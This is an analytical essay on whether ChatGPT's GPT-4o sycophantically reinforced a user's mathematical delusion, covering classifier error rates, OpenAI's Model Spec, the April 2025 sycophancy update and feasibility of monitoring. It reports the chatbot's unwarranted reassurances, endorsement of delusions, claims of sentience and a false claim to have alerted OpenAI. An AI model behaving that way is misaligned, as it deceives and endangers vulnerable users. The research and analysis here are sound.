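Two researchers read every message flagged for the most sensitive codes. They kept 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts. Moore and colleagues recommend using their tool only to compute broad statistics or to select messages for people to read, which seems right given these results.

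Long conversations also cause a problem when the study counts people instead of messages. All 19 logs contained at least one user message expressing romantic interest in the chatbot, but only 15 contained five or more. Even a threshold of five gives limited protection against false positives. The shortest log has 125 messages, about half of them from the chatbot, and a code with the average false positive rate of 11.8% would produce around seven false flags on the chatbot's messages alone. Findings that "all participants" experienced something are therefore weaker than the message percentages.

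The study partly supports Adler's result. Researchers using a different classifier on other people's transcripts also found sycophancy in most of the chatbot's messages, so his percentages are not peculiar to OpenAI's tools or to one conversation. But everyone in the study reported harm, and the researchers removed logs without delusions, so there is no comparison group of people who used chatbots heavily and came to no harm. Moore and colleagues state that several of their codes can occur in conversations without delusions, and they do not suggest using the list to tell delusional logs from others.

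### What counts as an unusual rate

Without rates for ordinary ChatGPT conversations, the 85% rate may be specific to Brooks's transcript or typical of the model. Suppose the same classifier flags 60% of ChatGPT's messages in ordinary conversations. A sample of 200 messages would then have about 120 flags, compared with about 170 for Brooks. Chance alone would almost never produce a gap of 50, so his conversation would be more agreeable than average. But about 120 of the 170 flags would be expected in an ordinary sample of the same size.

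Whether Brooks's transcript would stand out depends on how much ordinary conversations differ from one another. If their rates followed a bell curve around 60% with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, about one conversation in twenty would reach 85%. On a service with hundreds of millions of users, that would be a huge number of conversations. With a standard deviation of five points, almost none would reach 85%. Calling Brooks's transcript exceptional therefore requires knowing the spread of rates among ordinary conversations as well as the average.

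If the ordinary rate were also 85%, the transcript would be typical on this measure, which would weaken the case that the flags could have singled Brooks out. But it would be a more serious finding about ChatGPT, because it would mean that ChatGPT was agreeing without reservation with nearly everyone.

A comparison would also help with classifier error. At 95% sensitivity and 30% specificity, the worst case considered earlier, a classifier would flag at least 70% of messages in any large set of conversations. If it flagged only 60% in ordinary conversations, and its error rates were the same for Brooks's transcript, that worst case would be ruled out and the true rate for his transcript would be at least 71%. Equal error rates would also make the observed gap smaller than the real one. At 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity, flag rates of 85% and 60% correspond to true rates of 87% and 53%.

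The 60% is invented, but there is evidence that rates in ordinary conversations can be high. Klem and Peters' judge flagged validation in about 96% of ChatGPT-5.3's replies to the Reddit posts. The true figure is probably lower, because the judge over-flagged, and validation is a different label from agreement. Still, the flag rate was higher than either of Adler's, even though these were single replies about everyday quarrels with no sign of delusion.

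*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) measured sycophancy in about 10,000 short conversations. Before talking to a chatbot, the 1,500 participants said which way they were leaning on choices such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it, and it was more agreeable than disagreeable in all 30 tasks. A language model produced the ratings, which correlated strongly with those of human research assistants. Despite the chatbot's sycophancy, the conversations on average moved people's choices away from their initial leanings. A conversation can evidently be measurably sycophantic without doing the user obvious damage, at least when it is brief and about an assigned task.

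The closest thing to a published baseline for V2 itself is the trial by Phang and colleagues. They ran the classifiers on 31,857 conversations from 981 people, who were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. But they reported flags by conversation, while Adler reported a share of messages, so the results can't be compared directly unless someone recounts the trial's flags by message. Most of the participants also used ChatGPT for little more than the required minimum.

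Comparing transcripts from different kinds of users can mislead, as the same study shows. On the platform, voice conversations triggered most V1 classifiers three to ten times as often as text conversations did. But when the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text, text conversations triggered the classifiers for assistant messages most often. The difference on the platform probably arose because people looking for emotional conversation tend to choose voice, not because voice makes ChatGPT more emotional. A similar difference between users could distort a comparison between Brooks and the average person asking ChatGPT for a recipe.

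Results also depend on which version of the product is tested. Klem and Peters sent the same posts to ChatGPT through its consumer website and through OpenAI's developer interface. Their judge classified 93% of the website replies as accepting the user's framing, compared with 63% of those from the developer interface. Someone who built a baseline for Brooks by sending new prompts to the developer interface could get a rate far too low and conclude that his transcript was extraordinary.

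The right comparison also depends on the claim. Showing that Brooks's conversation was unusual for ChatGPT would require a random sample of conversations with the same model from the same weeks. For linking the flagged replies to delusions, a better comparison group would be people who spent many hours discussing their own theories with ChatGPT without becoming delusional. If ChatGPT agreed with them just as often, the rate of agreement alone would not distinguish their conversations from those of people who did become delusional.

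Outsiders would struggle to collect the second group, because people whose long conversations ended well have little reason to send them to researchers. OpenAI could find such conversations much more easily. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised records of borderline cases, in which a pattern of use looked worrying but nobody reported harm.

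## Whether flagged replies show a breach of the Model Spec

ChatGPT could have agreed with Brooks far more often than with other users without breaking OpenAI's rules. People who say it broke them may mean that particular replies departed from the Model Spec, that the model tended to give such replies, or that OpenAI's training caused that tendency. A careful reader with the transcript can check particular replies against the Model Spec. Testing the claim about the model's tendency requires experiments, and testing the claim about training requires records that only OpenAI holds.

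### The rules in May 2025

OpenAI's *Model Spec* of 11 April 2025 was in force during Brooks's conversation. OpenAI has since revised the document, but it would be unfair to judge replies from May by the version of 27 October 2025. Four sections of the April version are relevant to the case.

The Model Spec's section "Don't be sycophantic" states that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". On objective questions, the facts in its answer should not depend on how the user phrases them, and it should not change its stance solely to agree with the user. When a user asks for a critique, it should be a "firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise".

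"Do not lie" prohibits intentionally untrue statements, including white lies told to make someone feel better. It also prohibits withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding.

"Express uncertainty" calls for more caution when a mistake could do serious harm. It ranks a "confident wrong answer" last, below both a hedged wrong answer and no answer.

"Support users in mental health discussions" tells the assistant to acknowledge people's feelings, gently suggest further support when appropriate and avoid "unrealistic reassurances". The assistant should not offer diagnoses and should never change or quit the conversation. The section does not mention delusions. Brooks thought he was discussing mathematics, so it is debatable whether the section applied to him before he became distressed.

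Each section also has a level of authority. Users and developers cannot override platform-level rules. The sections on sycophancy, lying and mental health are at user level, so a user can override them, but only with an explicit instruction. The section on uncertainty is a guideline, and context alone can override it.

The Model Spec's levels of authority matter in a conversation that lasted 300 hours, because an excited tone that built up over weeks might arguably override the guideline on uncertainty but not the section on sycophancy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that user-level defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes".

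### Warranted agreement and mere agreement

The table sets each section beside the nearest question from Adler's results or from V1, the first set of classifiers.

| Section of the Model Spec | What a reader has to decide | Nearest classifier question |
|---|---|---|
| Don't be sycophantic | Did the assistant agree only to please, or praise work that needed criticism? | Does the message show unwavering agreement, or affirm the user's uniqueness? |
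| Do not lie | Did the assistant mislead the user or leave out something important? | Does the assistant claim to be sentient? |
| Express uncertainty | Was the assistant more confident than the evidence and the stakes allowed? | Does the message show unwavering agreement? |
| Support users in mental health discussions | Did the reply acknowledge the user's feelings without false comfort, and suggest help if appropriate? | Does the conversation show vulnerability? |

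The classifiers match the Model Spec poorly on honesty, because a claim of sentience is only one of many things a chatbot might say falsely. They also match it poorly on distress, because the vulnerability question is about the user's state, not how well the assistant responded to it.

Even a classifier for unwavering agreement, which seems a closer match to the Model Spec's rules, could easily flag a reply that OpenAI approves and pass one that it marks as a violation. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks whether it is okay to celebrate Independence Day. OpenAI approves a reply that begins with "Absolutely!" and marks as a violation a more guarded reply that urges critical reflection on the nation's history.

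A classifier can also miss a reply that breaches the Model Spec. In one example, a user shares a definition of the electoral college and calls the definition "kind of bad". One of the replies OpenAI marks as a violation contradicts the user by calling it great and suggests no changes. OpenAI labels this reply sycophantic, presumably because the praise is empty, but a classifier that tests for agreement with the user should answer "no".

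Whether agreement breaches the Spec depends on whether it was warranted and served the user. The classifier detects only whether a reply agreed, so its 85% flag rate doesn't measure how often replies breached the Spec. The breach rate might be much lower if Brooks was often right about small things. It could in principle be higher, because a reply can break the Spec's honesty rules without agreeing with anyone.

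### Judging particular replies

To show that a reply departed from the Spec, someone has to read it together with Brooks's message and compare both with the relevant section. Sycophancy is harder to show because the Spec prohibits changing a stance *solely to agree*. If ChatGPT would have called the formula correct whoever asked and however they phrased it, its answer was a mathematical error and not sycophancy in this sense. One way to check would be to submit the same formula without Brooks's enthusiasm, perhaps as a stranger's work with a request to find the flaw.

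Other parts of the Model Spec don't need that test. A firm sounding board would not have assured Brooks more than fifty times that his discovery was real, whatever the cause. Where the reassurances were confident, they were also the kind of answer OpenAI ranks last. An explicit instruction to flatter him could have changed this verdict, but Brooks repeatedly asked whether his discovery was real, which is close to the opposite instruction.

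The clearest departure from the Model Spec is ChatGPT's false claim to Brooks that it had alerted OpenAI. Under a platform-level section on following instructions, an assistant that cannot do what a user wants should say so explicitly. This judgment doesn't depend on whether the falsehood was "intentional", which is hard to determine for a language model. OpenAI's examples of violations include a similar reply, in which the assistant tells a frightened user that it is contacting the police right now.

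This evidence of a breach comes from reading the transcript, and it would be just as good if nobody had run a classifier.

### Replaying conversations

Even several hundred bad replies could come from an unusual conversation. To show that the model was disposed to give them, researchers need to replay the same messages in fresh sessions and with other models. Brooks did an informal version of this when he turned to Gemini, but Gemini was a different model and had not spent three weeks building the theory with him, so the episode cannot show which difference mattered.

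*DelusionEval* comes closest to the proper test. It uses 589 stretches of conversation, each up to 20 messages long, from 18 people who reported psychological harm. For each user message, it gives a model the original conversation up to that point and scores the model's next reply. It never adds these replies to the conversation, so every model responds to the same history.

GPT-4o gave sycophantic replies 35.5% of the time, near the top of the models' range of 9.9% to 37.6%. On a group of behaviors that includes endorsing delusions, it scored 50.3%, compared with 32.3% for the older GPT-4 Turbo and 15.6% for the newer GPT-5.4. The users' words were the same for every model, so they cannot explain these gaps. This is good evidence that GPT-4o was more likely than some other models to go along with delusions.

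In the same experiment, the original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, scored 62.2% for sycophancy and 86.2% for the delusional behaviors, much higher than GPT-4o did when the researchers reran it on the same stretches. The researchers expected a drop because they had picked stretches that showed the behaviors, and this selection explains part of it. Suppose a chatbot flatters the user half the time in response to a certain kind of message, and a researcher keeps only the cases where it did. The original rate is then 100%, and a rerun gives about 50%, although the chatbot hasn't changed.

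They also suggest that the original chats may have differed from the replay, for example by using another system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model), memories from other conversations, or another snapshot of GPT-4o. Anyone replaying Brooks's transcript would face the same uncertainty, and should at least replay a random sample of his messages and not only the most alarming ones.

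### The Princeton audit

System prompts and other product features are a serious complication because most researchers test models through the API, the programming interface for software developers, while people like Brooks use ChatGPT itself. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. The researchers ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each in early October 2025. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user open to strange ideas. The 14 opening messages covered conspiracy theories, possible mania, home-made theories and similar subjects.

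For the ChatGPT conversations, research assistants copied each message across by hand. Two assistants then graded every reply, rating the strength of each instance of a behavior from 1 to 3. The scores below are average totals per turn.

| Behavior | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
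| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

In ChatGPT, GPT-4o was about twice as sycophantic as GPT-5 and reinforced delusions more than three times as much. That fits the *DelusionEval* results and strengthens the case that GPT-4o itself tended to behave this way.

How users reached the model also made a large difference. GPT-4o reinforced delusions nearly twice as strongly through the API as in ChatGPT, although OpenAI presented the two as essentially the same model. The difference in sycophancy was small enough to be due to chance. But Klem and Peters found that ChatGPT's website accepted users' framing more often than the API did, so researchers can't correct an API result by assuming that ChatGPT always behaves better or always behaves worse.

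Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results with those of an earlier benchmark from August 2025. GPT-4o's results had hardly changed. GPT-5's bad behaviors outweighed its good ones about tenfold in August, but in October the good ones clearly outweighed the bad, even though both tests used the same model name. A replay today under the name "GPT-4o" might likewise use a different model from the one Brooks used.

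The October results for GPT-4o in ChatGPT may understate the problem in May. OpenAI had recently announced that it might send sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to a different model, and this would make the product look safer than GPT-4o itself. The two assistants also agreed little on whether a reply was sycophantic (kappa = 0.195), although the main results held whichever grader the researchers used.

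### Long conversations, memory and custom instructions

The length of Brooks's conversation is the most obvious rival explanation for the replies. A language model takes the earlier conversation as part of its input and tends to continue the patterns in it. After a few hundred messages about a historic discovery, more praise for it is a natural continuation.

For *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues at the City University of New York and King's College London invented a user called Lee, who is depressed and withdrawn and comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. One researcher played Lee in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5. By the end, the chatbot claimed to be conscious and Lee believed he could edit reality.

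The team then gave this history to five models as if it were their own, followed by a test message. In one message the user sought support for stopping psychiatric medication, and in another for cutting off family. Each model received 12 such messages with no history, with the first 50 turns, and with all 116 turns. It received four more with the full history only. People who did not know which model had written a reply scored it from 0 to 3 on several risky and protective behaviors.

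GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with half the history and 2.12 with all of it. Its safety score fell from 0.71 to 0.15. GPT-4o denied having consciousness or emotions when given no history, but described itself as an emergent mind when given the full history. Context clearly mattered, but Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 received the same history, and their safety scores rose as it grew longer.

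How a model responds to a long delusional conversation is part of its disposition, so long context is not really an alternative explanation. GPT-4o responded badly to such conversations. But the two safer models came out in late 2025, so their results don't show that OpenAI could have built a model like them by May. Luke Nicholls, the lead researcher, told 404 Media that he doubted the companies had anticipated these harms, but that recent progress makes it reasonable to expect better from them now (*Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*).

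*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), a later experiment that used its own protocol to follow a worsening condition, criticizes this study for testing only five models and using a less controlled script. The criticism of the script carries limited weight, because the researcher improvised only while creating the history and every model then received the same text. A bigger limitation is that this study used one invented user and usually one reply per test.

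Nicholls and colleagues scored praise separately from accepting a delusion, and the two did not reliably occur together. GPT-4o strongly accepted delusional premises (2.13 out of 3) but flattered users only mildly (1.00). Adler's label for affirming the user's uniqueness may therefore be a poor indicator of delusion acceptance, the more dangerous behavior.

Other evidence on conversation length is mixed. In *DelusionEval*, adding 100 earlier messages raised the rate of delusional behaviors by about four percentage points, after allowing for how often the chatbot had already shown them, but had no clear effect on sycophancy. Moore and colleagues found declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience much more often in longer conversations, but these may have prolonged the conversations rather than resulted from their length.

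GPT-4o could process at most 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. That is roughly 94,000 words, less than a tenth of Brooks's transcript. According to the Spec, ChatGPT shortens very long conversations, keeping the newest and most relevant parts. By the third week, the model was probably no longer receiving the early sessions, including any doubts that Brooks or ChatGPT had expressed in them. A faithful replay would have to give the model the same text it received at each point, and the transcript alone doesn't show what that text was.

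Memory might have carried parts of the theory into later conversations. ChatGPT can store facts about a user and supply them to the model later, and OpenAI has said that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. Neither audit tested memory. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats to keep one conversation from affecting the next, and Nicholls and colleagues used the API.

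Custom instructions, which users write to shape ChatGPT's behavior, might explain why the model flattered someone. If they explicitly requested flattery, the flattery might not have broken any rule. Brooks could settle this by publishing his settings from May 2025, if he still has them. The best experiment would replay his messages with and without his stored memories and instructions.

None of these explanations would by itself make the replies compliant. Under the Spec, the assistant should not let its own earlier messages influence how it interprets higher-level principles, so a model that kept endorsing the formula because it had already endorsed it fifty times would still be in breach.

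### The April 2025 update

Most of the support for the claim that training produced the disposition comes from an episode that ended just before Brooks's conversation. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

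OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The much more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, acknowledges that besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

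The second account explains how such a change can happen. In the last stage of training, the model writes replies to prompts, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. Different signals measure whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe, whether it fits the Model Spec or whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals affect which replies the model learns to give.

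The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Each change had looked helpful when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Training can reward flattery without anyone choosing to do so. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the main signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user feedback scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user feedback has the rest, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.58. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65.

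Before the release, the results of OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody had told them to look for sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of the approval process. OpenAI released the update because of the user results and later called this "the wrong call".

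Training may not have been the only cause. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects public remarks by OpenAI staff. In one, the model designer Aidan McLaughlin wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI's quick fix on the Sunday night changed only the system prompt, which also suggests that the prompt had considerable influence.

### What the update explains about May

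By 2 May, OpenAI had moved GPT-4o's traffic back to the earlier version, so the encouraging replies Brooks received that month did not come from the version OpenAI had withdrawn. The extra reward signal in the April update cannot have directly caused those replies, unless OpenAI brought it back in a later version.

The rollback doesn't show that the earlier version was fine. OpenAI described the earlier version as "more balanced", which only compares it with the withdrawn one. The company had no release test for sycophancy, so it had little basis for saying how sycophantic either version was, and neither account gives a figure. OpenAI also wrote that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

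Nicholls and colleagues tested the original GPT-4o from May 2024, which was almost a year older than the withdrawn update, and it still went along with Lee's delusion. The tendency to accept a user's false premises therefore existed well before April 2025. By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, any of which may have made the tendency worse.

The April episode shows that changes in a single release could make GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI identified reward signals as a central cause. Training is therefore a plausible source of the milder sycophancy in the version Brooks used. Proving this would require the reward signals and weights for that version, along with sycophancy scores from before and after each change. OpenAI could get stronger evidence by retraining the model without a suspect signal and comparing the two versions.

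In July 2025, Georgetown Law listed questions that OpenAI had not answered publicly, including how the April update had scored on internal safety measures and what the company had changed after the rollback. Showing that a reply broke the Spec doesn't require this information, but without it, the claim that training made ChatGPT break the Spec is guesswork.

### An aim, not a guarantee

OpenAI could reply that it never promised perfect behavior in the Spec. The company states in the April text that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In 2026, OpenAI called the document a target and gave four reasons why models miss it: training may lag behind new text, it may accidentally teach the wrong behavior, it cannot cover every situation, and models may generalize from it in unintended ways.

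The Model Spec is a target, so a reply that departs from it is not necessarily a broken promise, nor is it by itself evidence of bad faith or carelessness. It is still a departure. OpenAI says that a public target helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature", and that it treats behavior learned from training that conflicts with the Spec as a serious bug. By that standard, fifty reassurances about a false discovery were a bug. OpenAI also says that it usually writes the Spec to describe behavior no more than about three months ahead of its current models. If it was already working that way in April 2025, avoiding sycophancy was a near-term goal.

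OpenAI has measured how often its models comply with the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test of 596 short conversations, each aimed at one clause. Another model grades each reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counts as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Instant 82%, GPT-5.4 Thinking 87% and GPT-5 Thinking 89%, the highest score. Some of the gap reflects changes to the Spec after OpenAI had trained the older models.

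*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, an outside audit, used an automated agent to create adversarial scenarios and then checked the suspect replies against the Spec. It found violation rates of 11.7% for GPT-4o and 3.6% for GPT-5.2 but, from outside the company, could not isolate the cause of the improvement. OpenAI's own test found a higher failure rate for GPT-4o, 28%, probably because the two tests use different scenarios and thresholds for failure.

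Both results suggest that GPT-4o departed from the Spec regularly, and not only with a few users, but neither gives a rate for conversations like Brooks's. Guo and Wolfe caution that their prompts are simple, everyday ones and that the scores are not weighted by how serious a failure is or how often each situation arises in real use. A clumsy haiku can therefore count as much as a false assurance to someone in trouble. OpenAI plans to add longer conversations to the test.

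## Whether the developer could have caught the episode as it happened

OpenAI can check its models against the Model Spec at any time. To help Brooks, it would have had to notice his conversation in May 2025, among those of hundreds of millions of other people, while he still believed in his formula. Nolan reports Adler's view that OpenAI should have been able to flag some of ChatGPT's behavior as it happened. Four things would have to be true:

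1. Suitable classifiers existed by May 2025.
2. OpenAI could run them on text conversations as people had them.
3. The results would have set Brooks apart from other users.
4. A person or a program could have acted on the results in time to help.

OpenAI had the classifiers and could almost certainly have run them. It is much less clear that they would have distinguished Brooks from other users. How well they needed to do so depends on what OpenAI would have done in response to a flag.

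### Running the classifiers on live conversations

OpenAI published the EmoClassifiers two months before Brooks's conversation. It had already run V1 on 398,707 text and voice conversations from October and November 2024, in a preliminary analysis by Phang and colleagues. They removed personal details first, so V1's flags did not identify particular users.

Their main study covered only English conversations in ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, but it did follow individual users. Each day, the researchers identified the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages and added any newcomers to a list. A program then classified the conversations of everyone on the list and attached the labels to internal user identifiers. For each user with at least 14 days of activity, the researchers fitted a line to the daily share of flagged conversations, and they found that the share was rising for a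 small group of these users.

A text version of this would have come close to a system for noticing someone like Brooks. He used the chatbot fourteen hours a day, so he would probably have been on any list of the heaviest users. But Phang and colleagues don't describe any way to act on a label, and V1 had no question about agreement or grandiose beliefs.

OpenAI's classifiers were probably fast enough to catch the episode as it happened. In *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it automatically blocked replies its classifiers identified as contrary to the model's safety training. A classifier has to work within seconds to do that. OpenAI did not say when the blocking began, so the post is only indirect evidence about May.

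Asking all 53 of V2's questions about every reply would be impractical because it would take 53 extra model calls per reply, perhaps more computing than the chat itself. A monitoring team could instead ask fewer questions about fewer replies. Suppose the heaviest 1% of users receive 10% of all replies, and the team asks two questions about one in ten of those. That would take 20 calls for every 1,000 replies on the platform, instead of 53,000.

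### 560,000 people among 800 million

The best-known figures on how many users might need help come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). The company estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people, as The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* notes.

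That is a lot of people, but the base rate, the share of the whole population with the condition, is very low. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 504,000 users and wrongly flag about 8 million, so only 6% of the flagged users would be true cases. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value.

| Assumed false positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
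|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 504,000 | 7,994,000 | 6% |
| 0.1% | 504,000 | 799,000 | 39% |
| 0.01% | 504,000 | 80,000 | 86% |

In every row, the classifier also misses 56,000 people. The error rates are assumptions, because OpenAI did not publish any with its estimate. OpenAI did explain in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of rare cases. It added that even a highly accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

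False flags also build up. At 0.1% a week, a user with no such signs would have a 5% chance of at least one false flag over a year if the errors were independent. Across 800 million users, that is about 40 million people. But some people, such as a novelist whose main character is a prophet, would probably trigger the classifier repeatedly, so the same number of false flags would fall on fewer people.

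The 0.07% is a classifier estimate, and Georgetown Law (2025) criticized OpenAI for not describing its method in detail. Because the condition is so rare, even tiny classification errors can substantially change the estimate. Suppose OpenAI's system flagged 0.07% of users, with 90% sensitivity and a 0.05% false positive rate, and OpenAI did not correct for these errors. The formula applied earlier to Adler's 85% would then give a true rate of about 0.02%, or 180,000 people. At that base rate, about 17% of the flags from the classifier in the table's middle row would be correct, not 39%.

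Some published error rates look much better than the assumed ones. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) used OpenAI's labels to pick out mental health conversations from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations. Compared with human review, the labels had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 100%. But recognizing that a conversation concerns mental health is easier than recognizing a delusion that looks like mathematics. HealthBench is also too small to establish error rates as low as a platform needs. Even if people had checked all 5,000 conversations and found no false positives, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.06%, which would mean about 480,000 false flags a week on ChatGPT.

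OpenAI's estimate also covers psychosis and mania from any cause. Delusions that a chatbot has encouraged must be rarer, though nobody knows by how much. Kommersant's *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026) describes a search of patient records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The researchers found 28 patients whose chatbot use had worsened their condition and blurred their sense of what was real, or 0.013% of everyone who had received psychiatric care there. This figure can't be converted into a rate for ChatGPT users, since it leaves out people who never sought care and patients whose doctors didn't record that they used AI. If one weekly user in 100,000 were in a state like Brooks's, more than 99% of the users flagged by a classifier with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false positive rate would be false positives.

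Medical history would not have helped much, even if OpenAI had had access to it. Of the Vanderbilt patients, 61% were having their first episode of psychosis, and Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, describes such patients as possibly the most vulnerable group. Brooks had no history of mental illness, so any warning had to come from how he was using ChatGPT.

### Agreement, the user's own words, and hours of use

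Adler's agreement label is a poor screening test by itself because it describes ChatGPT's messages, while OpenAI would be looking for a condition in the user. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that one ordinary conversation in twenty contains as much agreement as Brooks's did. Even if 90% of the people in trouble had conversations like his, the label would flag about 40 million users, of whom about 1.2% would be true cases.

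Adding other signs helps a lot. The next table assumes that 80% of true cases and 1% of other users write about grandiose beliefs or going without sleep. It also assumes that half of true cases and 1% of other users spend very long hours in conversation for a week. All these rates are invented, and the calculation treats the signs as independent.

| Signs required | True cases caught | Users flagged | Positive predictive value |
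|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 90% | 40.5 million | 1.2% |
| High agreement and the user's own words | 72% | 803,000 | 50% |
| High agreement, the user's own words and long hours | 36% | 206,000 | 98% |

In practice, the signs would overlap, because a long fantasy game can involve constant agreement, grand claims and many hours of chat with nothing wrong. If 0.2% of other users showed both high agreement and worrying language, rather than the 0.05% that independence implies, the 50% in the table would fall to 20%. Requiring every sign also misses most of the people in trouble. A score that adds up the evidence would be better, because someone with two very strong signs could trigger it without the third.

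Hours of use are probably the most useful thing to add. Phang and colleagues found that total usage predicted emotional engagement with ChatGPT better than any other factor they examined. Morrin and colleagues (2026) argue that mental health risk in chatbot use develops over time, which is a good reason to follow a user over days rather than judge single messages.

Counting hours also takes little computing and needs no language model. OpenAI could have counted hours first and run classifiers only on the conversations of people above some threshold. Brooks would have passed almost any threshold, though perhaps not in the first few days. Some programmers and people who share an account would have passed it too, so OpenAI would still have needed the classifiers.

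### What a flag would set off

A positive predictive value of 6% means about 16 false alarms for every correct flag. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the developer does about a flag. Acting on the flags does more good than harm if, on average, it helps a person in trouble more than 16 times as much as it harms a person flagged by mistake.

A message suggesting a break could easily pass that test. At a 1% false positive rate, about 8 million people a week would see one they didn't need and lose a few seconds each. *AI craziness mitigation efforts* lists another small change Adler proposed, raising the threshold for the chatbot to ask follow-up questions. A program could trigger both this change and his nudges to start a new chat based on the length of a conversation alone, without judging the user's mental state.

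Users are more likely to object to being switched to a more careful model, because they may be attached to the one they chose. OpenAI tested such a system in September 2025, and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged "strong reactions" from users in a statement that Willison (2025) reprinted. Turley said that the system switched models temporarily, one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

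Human review is far more demanding. With a 0.1% false positive rate, reviewers would receive 1.3 million cases a week. At ten minutes each, those cases would take about 5,400 full-time reviewers, or 35,000 at a 1% false positive rate. Ten minutes is also very little time to review a conversation of a million words. OpenAI could send reviewers only the highest-scoring cases, but it would miss more people.

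Calling the police on every flag would be indefensible. Even at a 0.1% false positive rate, officers would visit about 800,000 people a week who were not in crisis. A visit can also go badly when the flag is correct. Nolan describes a man with delusions about ChatGPT who died in an encounter with police in April 2025, after his father had called them hoping to get him a psychiatric evaluation.

The less disruptive responses are therefore the ones to consider for Brooks, but it is hard to know whether they would have worked. Someone who thinks the world depends on him could easily dismiss a reminder to take a break. Switching him to a more skeptical model seems more promising, given his repeated questions about the discovery and Gemini's later success.

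OpenAI would first have had to build a way to switch flagged conversations to another model. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, published on 2 September 2025, describes the router that chooses between models in real time as recently introduced. But OpenAI could presumably have given flagged conversations a different system prompt, since it had changed GPT-4o's prompt for everyone in a single night that April.

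### Monitoring the model instead of its users

OpenAI could also have used the classifiers to look for a bad version of the model, without trying to identify individual users. Suppose it draws 10,000 replies at random from each of two versions, one reply per conversation, and the agreement classifier flags 60% of the old version's replies and 63% of the new one's. Chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 1.4 percentage points only one time in twenty, so the new version is very likely more agreeable. This comparison doesn't depend on how common psychosis is, and a classifier with substantial error can still be useful for it, provided it makes the same kinds of errors on both versions.

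Catching the episode as it happened was the most achievable use of the classifiers in spring 2025. The April update to GPT-4o is the sort of change they might have revealed. They would have been less useful in May, after the rollback, because a comparison with April might have shown an improvement. To find fault with the restored version, OpenAI would have needed a standard for how much agreement was too much, or a less agreeable model to compare it with.

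An average can also hide harm to a few people. Phang and colleagues warn that effects on a small group of heavy users may not be noticeable in samples from the whole platform. OpenAI could have dealt with this by sampling very long conversations separately, still without recording whose they were.

### The privacy objection

To notice Brooks himself, OpenAI would have had to analyze the conversations of a vast number of people who had not asked for it. Each flag would amount to a record that the company suspected someone of psychosis. Given the error rates above, most of those records could easily be wrong, and they might leak or end up in court. People who knew about the screening, including some who have nobody else to talk to, might also stop confiding in ChatGPT.

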